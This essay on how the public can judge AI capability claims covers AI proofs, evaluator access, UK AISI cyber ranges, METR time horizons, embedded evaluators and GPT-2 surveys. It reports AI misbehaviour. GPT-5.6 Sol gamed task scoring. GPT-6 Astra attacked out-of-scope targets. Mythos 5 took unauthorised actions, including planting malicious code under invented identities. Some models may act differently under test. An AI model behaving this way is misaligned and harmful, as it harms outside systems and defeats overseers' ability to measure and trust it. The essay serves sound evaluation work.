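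Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof uses, calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026) reports that specialists who reviewed the proof broadly agreed it was correct. In late October, kwnorton's *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* noted that Dunn believed the 11/12 version was correct but that he was still reviewing its argument and sources with colleagues. This is very strong evidence that the model can do advanced mathematics. It is weaker evidence about what the model does alone, because this work did not follow OpenAI's fixed procedure and humans edited the 11/12 version for readability.

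The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude in November confirms OpenAI's conclusion, because if every important zero has a real part of 1/2, none can have one above 7/8. The argument in OpenAI's manuscripts could still contain a mistake.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean's small central program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against a precisely stated theorem. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains that if the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms of Lean's library, no matter who wrote the proof. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code, which no human could check by reading. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians ran it through several different checkers, so an error could survive only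 if every checker had a bug that let it through.

People still have to check that the formal theorem means what its author says it means. If someone accidentally defined "prime" so that no number qualified, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is even. Checking the statement and its definitions usually takes much less work than checking the proof, but the person doing it has to understand the subject.

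The Lean proof may also differ from the paper published with it. OpenAI released both in September for its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models might have come up with two different proofs. Someone who read only the 166-page paper could therefore not rely on the Lean check as evidence that the paper's proof was correct.

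Outsiders can check nothing if the developer withholds both the proof and the model. In October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another famous problem, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists examined it. Until outsiders can read the proof, they can learn little from the announcement beyond what OpenAI believes its model can do.

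A correct proof may also be less original than it looks. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, had not known about those solutions. The work was useful, but it was evidence of skill at searching the literature rather than proving theorems. In a milder case in 2026, mathematicians found that an important step in one of GPT-6 Astra's results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019, as Scientific American reported.

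### Failed attempts and the choice of problems

How impressive a set of results is depends partly on how many attempts were behind it and who picked the problems. The table compares five sets of results from OpenAI models that were unreleased at the time.

| Set | Who chose the problems | Results | Problems attempted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten advances, 2026 | OpenAI | 10 | not published |
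| The October manuscripts, 2026 | OpenAI | 372 families | about 4,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős set, 2026 | Epoch AI | 2 with a fixed budget, reportedly 5 over all attempts | 68 |
| First Proof, 2026 | Outside mathematicians | at least 5 probably correct | 10 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | The organisers | 5 | 6 |

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents selected solutions from an early version of Astra. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company said the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices. The wording suggests $2,000 for all ten, although Willison took it to mean up to $2,000 each. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve. If there were 90 such failures,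 the cost per solution would be ten times the published figure.

OpenAI was more open about the October manuscripts. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives a rough success rate of about 9%. It is only rough because a family can contain several results and OpenAI left out results it judged less significant. The three-hour average covers only the published results. If the model also averaged three hours across all 4,000 problems, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family.

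OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland as saying that people should treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate them. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed them itself. If it tended to pose questions it could answer, its success rate would be lower on other people's questions.

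Work on a famous problem can cost far more. OpenAI said it had put millions of dollars of computing power into the Millennium Prize Problems, a group of seven that includes Navier–Stokes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A customer with three hours of ChatGPT Pro is unlikely to match that effort, even with the same model.

Epoch AI's Erdős set reduces the problem of selection because it is a fixed list of 68 open problems, so outsiders can see how many a model failed to solve. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) within a fixed budget, and reportedly five (7%) when all attempts counted. A company could truthfully announce only the five solutions, and each would be a real contribution to mathematics. But a mathematician reading the announcement would not learn that the model had failed on the other 63, and might badly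 overestimate its chance of solving the next problem.

### Sealed problems and contests

With open problems, nobody knows how hard they are, or whether some of them have a solution at all. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians tried a different design, called First Proof. They took ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, and gave AI developers a week to attempt them. As eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* notes, the problems had never appeared on the internet, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

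OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains an internal model's attempts at all ten First Proof problems. Because the mathematicians had fixed the list, OpenAI could not leave out the problems that went badly without readers noticing. The company first said that six solutions were probably right, then reduced this to five after experts found a fault in one. Outside grading matters because a developer can be confident in a faulty proof, as OpenAI was here.

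First Proof did not control how the developers worked. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI's researchers gave the model limited supervision and sometimes prompted it during the evaluation. An expert's good suggestion could turn a failure into a success, so the five solutions show what the model could do when it had some help. A reader would need the full record of those exchanges to learn what it could do alone.

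A contest adds fixed rules and, sometimes, official grading. In July 2025 OpenAI gave an experimental model that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best-known mathematics contest for school students. The model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access, and three former medallists graded its answers. Google DeepMind's model received the same score from the olympiad's own graders.

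Google DeepMind's score is more trustworthy than OpenAI's because official graders marked it, while OpenAI chose its own graders. The difference is small here because OpenAI also published its model's proofs, so any mathematician could mark them again. It would matter much more in a contest where the answers stayed private.

Even the official graders saw only the finished answers. Today Headline's *Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad* quotes Gregor Dolinar, the olympiad's president, as saying that the organisation could not validate how much computing power the companies had used or whether any humans had been involved. The article also notes that AI systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest, whereas each student works alone. Organisers could set a computing budget and a limit on submissions in advance, but they would need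 an observer on site or access to the company's logs to know whether it had kept to them.

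## Tests by evaluators whom the developer admits

Developers let some outsiders test a model, often before release, which allows them to watch it work instead of judging it by its published answers. OpenAI says it has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and long autonomous tasks. These evaluators can answer questions that an ordinary customer cannot, but they depend on the developer for the model, the time to test it and often permission to publish.

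### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It combines these into three levels, each including everything in the one below.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Matching term in the EU code |
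| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Queries, the model's reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a helpful-only version, and a switch for the classifiers | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, brief statements about internal tests, details of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | "best practice" |
| 2 | Token probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens, further training on the evaluator's own data, the classifiers' responses | Tool configurations, run settings, a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | "the state of the art" |
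| 3 | Activations, full control of further training, the classifiers themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | "more innovative" |

Even level 1 offers much more than an API. An evaluator who can turn off the classifiers and use a helpful-only version can usually tell whether a failure came from the model or from its safeguards, which the public testers of Fable 5 often had to guess. Level 2 adds further training, which recovered hidden skills most reliably in the experiments with locked models. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary further training as grey-box access, and use "white-box" only for evaluators who can also see activations and change how the training works. They write that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model.

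The last column relates the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, signatories should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It allows three standards for what is appropriate, but does not specify which kinds of access each one requires. Charnock and colleagues matched the standards to their levels based on what companies had already done, and they accept that others may read the code differently. They also think the code obliges signatories to give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the models' reasoning, for monitoring after release. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access", which also leaves unclear what kinds of access are required.

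The code is more specific about time and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Yet Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week, at most about a quarter of that minimum, to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. (Charnock and colleagues say "less than a week" in one place and "only 1 week" in another.)

In three weeks or less, evaluators can try standard prompts and public benchmarks, but they usually have no time to design new tests, build a harness suited to the model or repeat runs that failed for technical reasons. Apollo was concerned that Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception might be partly due to the model's awareness that it was being tested. Finding out would have required new experiments, which are hard to do in a week.

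If a test runs longer, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version the evaluators never saw. Developers that cannot wait for a longer test can partly compensate by providing token probabilities, which let evaluators get more precise results from fewer runs. But Charnock and colleagues do not think one kind of access can generally replace another. For example, an evaluator with complete documentation but only black-box access could still miss a backdoor.

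### UK AISI's network ranges

UK AISI tests models' hacking skill on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company network and takes 32 steps to complete. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A later checkpoint (a version saved later in training) succeeded in six of ten.

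These results show that the model can complete the attack without human help, but ten attempts leave its success rate very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result, is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts and about 26% to 88% for six.

The later checkpoint may be twice as good as the earlier one, or no better. If both had the same success rate, chance alone would divide nine successes in 20 attempts at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The institute would have needed roughly 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. The difference matters less for an attacker who can retry, because even a 7% success rate would give about an even chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

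Nobody outside Anthropic could have produced either figure without privileged access. Access also let a government body run the test on its own range, so the result did not depend on Anthropic's choice of task or on its grading.

The institute has since built harder ranges. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to build and represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike the earlier range, it has no planted route for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separately administered sections (corporate, management and research), encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on individual machines. The model starts on an attacker's computer with no login details and has to recover the hashed password of the research section's administrator.

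The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are much more precise than those for Mythos Preview, because the 95% interval for the success rate starts at about 74% for 12 successes in 12 runs and about 72% for 11 in 11.

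| Model | Median time | Median cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Stopping each run at 50 million, a generous budget by the standards of most benchmarks, would have cut off at least half of its successful runs. A few days of access may not be enough either, because a tester could finish only two typical GPT-6 Astra runs one after the other in five days. Running many copies at once helps, but if the tester found a fault only at the end of the first batch, much of the available time would already be gone.

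OpenAI let the institute test both models with their cyber safeguards disabled. A customer testing the public versions on the same range might have recorded mostly refusals and learned little about the models' skill.

The institute gave several reasons why the results may not fully apply to real networks. Zero Energy had no security staff watching for intruders, no real users and no cloud services, and one of Windows' main protections for passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The institute also misconfigured a router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems that they should have had to break into first.

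Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute considers its results a minimum and the models' real capabilities probably greater. That is reasonable for the task the models faced, but the router error made that task easier than the institute intended. The 12 successes therefore do not set a minimum for how often GPT-6.2 Astra could get into this network from outside. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

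Disabling safeguards can also reveal what a model tries to do without being asked. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) describes cybersecurity tests in which another language model simulated the whole environment. Astra attacked targets outside the test's limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI had turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block this behaviour and would have hidden it. The test measures how often the model attempts such attacks, but an attack that succeeds in simulation might not work on a real system.

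### METR's time horizons

METR expresses capability as a length of time. It measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(*a* × log₂(*h*/*t*))

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, *a* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses in its index. *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The model may finish the task much faster than a person would.

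If *h* is 16 hours and *a* is 0.6, the model would succeed on 77% of four-hour tasks and 23% of 64-hour ones. Its 80% horizon, the longest task it would be expected to complete four times in five, would be about 3.2 hours. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that someone can rely on the model to complete two days' work.

METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". It gave no upper limit because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. As with Epoch AI's index, a tiny change in a score near 100% changes the estimate a lot. With the same slope of 0.6, a model that passed 18 of 20 four-hour tasks (90%) would have a horizon of about 51 hours, and one that passed 19 (95%) would have a horizon of 120 hours.

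METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it graded cheating. The model sometimes cheated by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring to get an answer accepted without doing the work. METR estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

The highest of the three estimates for the model is about 24 times the lowest. The strict treatment suits someone who wants to hand over work, because a task the model cheated on is not done. It may underestimate the model's capability, since the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheated runs assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. If it cheated mainly when a task was too hard, the resulting horizon is too long. METR did not regard the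 figures as robust, and a reader who saw only one of them could not tell how uncertain it was.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships with the developers. METR assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download those models' weights. METR takes no payment for this work, but companies have given it access and tokens.

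Privileged access allowed METR to measure Mythos Preview, which most outsiders could not use at all. The main benefit of examining GPT-5.6 Sol closely was discovering that some apparent successes were not real. Evaluators can look for cheating in the record of a model's actions, but the model's reasoning may show it more clearly, and customers often see only a summary of that reasoning.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for releases, so it can cover models that the public may never see. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

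### When the developer says no

Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant this access through individually negotiated contracts that the public cannot read, and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The arrangement can also change quickly, as it did for the UK institute with Anthropic in 2026.

In September 2025, Anthropic said that it had given government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations, early safeguards and classifier data. A year later, it declined to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. People familiar with the matter said the decision had caused concern in the British government. The Cabinet Office replied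 only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. Only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the same restriction had applied to Mythos 5, which the institute had been able to test. The institute had recently recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm. Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls. These changes may be why the institute did not test Mythos 5.1, but neither Anthropic nor the institute has said so.

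Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Without a test by the institute, this important claim went unchecked. The institute was unusually well placed to check for an improvement because it had just seen Mythos 5 misbehave in its own tests. It could still do so after release if Anthropic gave it access, but its findings would come too late to affect the safeguards at launch.

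A refusal is weak evidence about the model, since a company might expect an embarrassing result but might also have security concerns, a tight schedule or a dispute over terms. The clearer effect is that the public record lacks a pre-release measurement of a successor comparable to the independent one it has for Mythos Preview.

### Who controls the report

Evaluators who get access may still be unable to publish everything they find. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that they should have "editorial independence". But in October Reuters, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could reveal trade secrets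 or take them to a rival.

According to these sources, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. For new firms, it said, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may say whether it made major redactions.

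The unnamed sources and the companies may be describing different stages of the same negotiations. The restrictions in existing contracts are better documented. Reuters saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, but confidential details of how a model works may also be the best evidence of what it can do. If an evaluator reports that a model could help with a cyberattack but has to leave out the transcript, readers cannot check whether the attack was realistic.

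Evaluators may also hold back to keep their access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

The two groups edited their report in response to OpenAI's comments on its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they acknowledged that, in some decisions about wording and redaction, they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. That admission makes their account more credible, but it also shows that a report may be incomplete even if the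 developer did not censor it.

More than 200 researchers signed a public letter in September asking for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed later that month, lists independent evaluation as one of its four measures. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how companies should conduct the evaluations.

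### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer's organisation under agreed terms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late, because the company may already have used it internally for months. The danger may also depend on the company's monitoring, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo therefore wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

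An embedded evaluator with access to a company's logs could also find out how many problems a model had attempted before it solved the ten that the company announced, or whether a researcher had suggested an important step. The evaluator could check whether the developer's internal harness gets better results than the one it gives outsiders.

After Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but had not yet decided what Faculty could see or how it would report. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. The table summarises the descriptions in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI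 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and how well OpenAI's monitors work |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss after training |
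| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to help OpenAI monitor and correct them |

All four mainly assess either a model's safeguards or its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. They may come across evidence of capability, but they will not produce a general estimate of how well an unreleased model can hack or design a pathogen. The public may therefore learn little more about what OpenAI's models can do, even if every pilot goes well.

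Apollo Research describes its terms more fully than the other evaluators do, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It says that six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

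Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may not publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

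OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, although Apollo may suggest others. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, based on a TechCrunch report, adds that OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. These exceptions could cover much of what an evaluator might want. Apollo's right to describe the restrictions is therefore important, because it lets readers tell whether Apollo looked for a problem and found none or was unable to look.

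Critics soon argued that this was not what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that nobody had access to Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She thought only two of the four groups could really speak to employees. In her view, conversations with staff matter because they show evaluators what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

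Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he agreed that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work, since it was mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

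In December, Apollo complained publicly about the scope of its work. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. Transluce also said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

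Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026), an article on an Arabic news site, reports a reply from a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said the part in question was the entire training run of the company's next frontier model. It also reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, reaffirmed the company's commitment to safety. Neither response is a detailed public answer from the company.

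Meinke and the staff member could both be right. A complete training run of a frontier model would give Apollo a great deal to study, and might well be the most useful single thing OpenAI could provide. But Apollo had announced that it would also look at testing and internal use, and it cannot learn from records of one training run how other models behave when OpenAI's employees use them.

### Why access is not evidence in itself

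Developers often name outside evaluators when they announce a model, but the names show only that the developer gave someone access. What the evaluators' work proves depends on what they tried, how likely their methods were to succeed, and what they could report.

Readers can roughly calculate how much it means when an evaluator finds nothing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and that evaluators never report a capability the model lacks. If an evaluator would find a real one 90% of the time, a clean result should lower the estimate to about 2%. If another evaluator with the same access would find it only 30% of the time, a clean result should lower the estimate only to about 15%.

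Evaluators with deep access to models may still misjudge most of them. In UK AISI's auditing games, the blue team could read the models' activations but misjudged four of the five models in the first round. An outsider who knew the team's level of access but not its results would have trusted its judgments far too much.

The developer's control over publication can weaken the evidence further. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of four evaluators independently has a 50% chance of missing it. If the developer can block unfavourable reports, it will have at least one favourable report to publish about 94% of the time. If all four evaluators must publish, readers will see only favourable reports about 6% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many evaluators the developer admitted and whether each was free to report.

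Privileged access still matters, since the UK institute could not have measured Mythos Preview without it. But an evaluator without special access who finds a working exploit provides better evidence of hacking skill than an embedded evaluator who publishes a general statement of confidence.

### Protecting both the model and the test

Some disputes between developers and evaluators arise because both have information to protect. A developer may want to keep its weights, training data or methods secret, and an evaluator may want to keep its questions from the developer in case they end up in training data. Giving evaluators more access increases the developer's risk. Even token probabilities can reveal a model's width, as Carlini and colleagues showed with OpenAI's API.

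The simplest protections are already available. Developers can let evaluators use some white-box tools through a special API while the weights stay on the company's servers, or have them work on site. They can limit each evaluator to the files it needs, log what it opens, and close its account on an agreed date. Reuters reports that the companies also discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. These measures mostly protect the developer and do little to hide an evaluator's questions, and staff may speak less frankly when an employee is watching.

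A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test. It is a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. The developer sends in the encrypted model, the evaluator sends in the encrypted test, and the enclave runs an agreed program and releases only the results that both have approved. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a calculation was correct without revealing everything that went into it. A developer could use one to show that a score came from a particular set of weights while keeping those weights secret.

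Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools probably need to handle large calculations more efficiently and be easier to operate. Secure enclaves, for example, still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two of their four levels of assurance were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. They placed the best current practice at only the first level, where auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

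Secrecy can also hinder a good evaluation. If an enclave had released only a pass rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR could not have seen which passes involved cheating. It needed to examine individual runs, which may contain information about a model's reasoning and tools that a developer wants to protect. The evaluator and the developer would still have to agree on who could read the transcripts and how much of them to publish.

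## How smaller and restricted versions shape public judgement

Someone who has never read a system card may still have a firm opinion of a company's AI, based on the version they can use or a score they saw in a headline. They may underestimate what the company has built after using a weaker version, or expect too much of the version they have after seeing a headline score.

### How credible readers found GPT-2

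In October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch ran a survey that came close to measuring how much a smaller version understates the capabilities of a withheld one. Their report is an appendix to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of three sizes of the model, all from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and unfinished sentences, but nobody discarded the bad stories.

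For each model size, about 200 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk each read a different story. They rated from 1 to 4 how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows the average ratings beside LAMBADA scores from OpenAI's GPT-2 paper. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word.

| Version of GPT-2 | Average credibility | LAMBADA accuracy |
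| --- | --- | --- |
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | 55.5% |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 60.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 63.2% |

The difference between the two larger versions was not statistically significant, but the survey was too small to detect a difference of 0.19 reliably. The versions may therefore not have been equally good. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about two points, the researchers would have needed over 1,700 readers per version. They also noted that 38 of the 200 readers gave the largest model's stories a 9 or 10, compared with 28 for the next size down, but chance would produce a gap that big nearly one time in five.

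The last increase in size improved LAMBADA scores about two-thirds as much as the previous increase did, but it improved credibility scores less than a third as much. An estimate of how well the 774-million-parameter version could stand in for the full model would therefore depend on the test used.

Credibility also depends on the reader. Many respondents said they couldn't follow the logic of their story, yet none said they thought a machine had written it. One rated their story favourably because it sounded like something President Trump would let happen. Another noticed that theirs described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. A model can get a high credibility score without knowing any facts about North Korea, and the score doesn't measure whether it can translate, summarise or write code.

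An earlier round of the research came closer to measuring capability. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen the GPT-2 articles, as a propagandist might. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the researchers rejected stories with obvious errors, including one that shifted from North Korea to a recipe for Easter cake.

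Choosing the best outputs can hide much of the difference between models. If a large model wrote a usable story half the time and a small one a tenth of the time, an editor would need an average of two attempts to get a usable story from the large model and ten from the small one. The models would still look alike in a survey of the chosen stories.

The surveys also didn't cover what GPT-2 could do after further training. Another of OpenAI's partners, the Middlebury Institute, trained it on extremist writing and found that it quickly picked up the vocabulary and most of the ideology. Ratings of the original model's stories about a cargo ship could not have predicted how well this would work.

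OpenAI used the surveys when deciding what to release. The first results made it more cautious, while the small difference between the two largest versions made it more inclined to publish the largest. Kreps, McCain and Brundage disclose in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) that OpenAI provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Brundage. Kreps paid for the research herself.

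### Judging the full GPT-2 from a distance

In February 2019 the public could run only the smallest version of GPT-2. It wrote that black-capped chickadees were native to Africa and that the solar system's only sun was Pluto. People who wanted to judge the full model had to rely on the scores and samples OpenAI published.

Ryan Lowe, a McGill University researcher and former OpenAI intern, was shocked by how good GPT-2's samples were. In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) called the model's story about English-speaking unicorns an incredible result, however many attempts it had taken. He knew that OpenAI had selected the story, and wanted to know how many different prompts the company had tried. But OpenAI had also published hundreds of unselected samples and said how many attempts each selected one took, and he thought this met the field's usual standard.

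Other researchers were unimpressed. IEEE Spectrum quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, calling the technology "unremarkable" and the research "perfectly ordinary". He and Lowe disagreed less than it seems, because a model can be much more capable than its predecessors without being original. Lowe accepted that OpenAI had invented no new algorithm and had just built a larger version of something familiar, but he thought it was important to see how well that worked.

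By November, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, could try the 774-million-parameter version. She prompted it with the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and it produced a fluent passage with links to two real but irrelevant scientific papers (Mitchell, 2019, *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*). She wrote that she began to understand why OpenAI had hesitated to release the full model, which could presumably do at least as well as the reduced version.

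That inference was sound, since a success by the smaller model is good evidence about a larger one trained the same way. Mitchell's argument from its failures was weaker. She had to run the program several times to get a coherent passage, and that passage contradicted itself. Another time, it wrote that boiling water turns into iced water. She concluded that GPT-2 had no internal model of the world. OpenAI had reported similar mistakes in the full model, which gave her some support, but such mistakes show only that a model's knowledge is unreliable. The full version was already public when her article appeared, so readers could repeat her test on it.

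### Bard and the lightweight LaMDA

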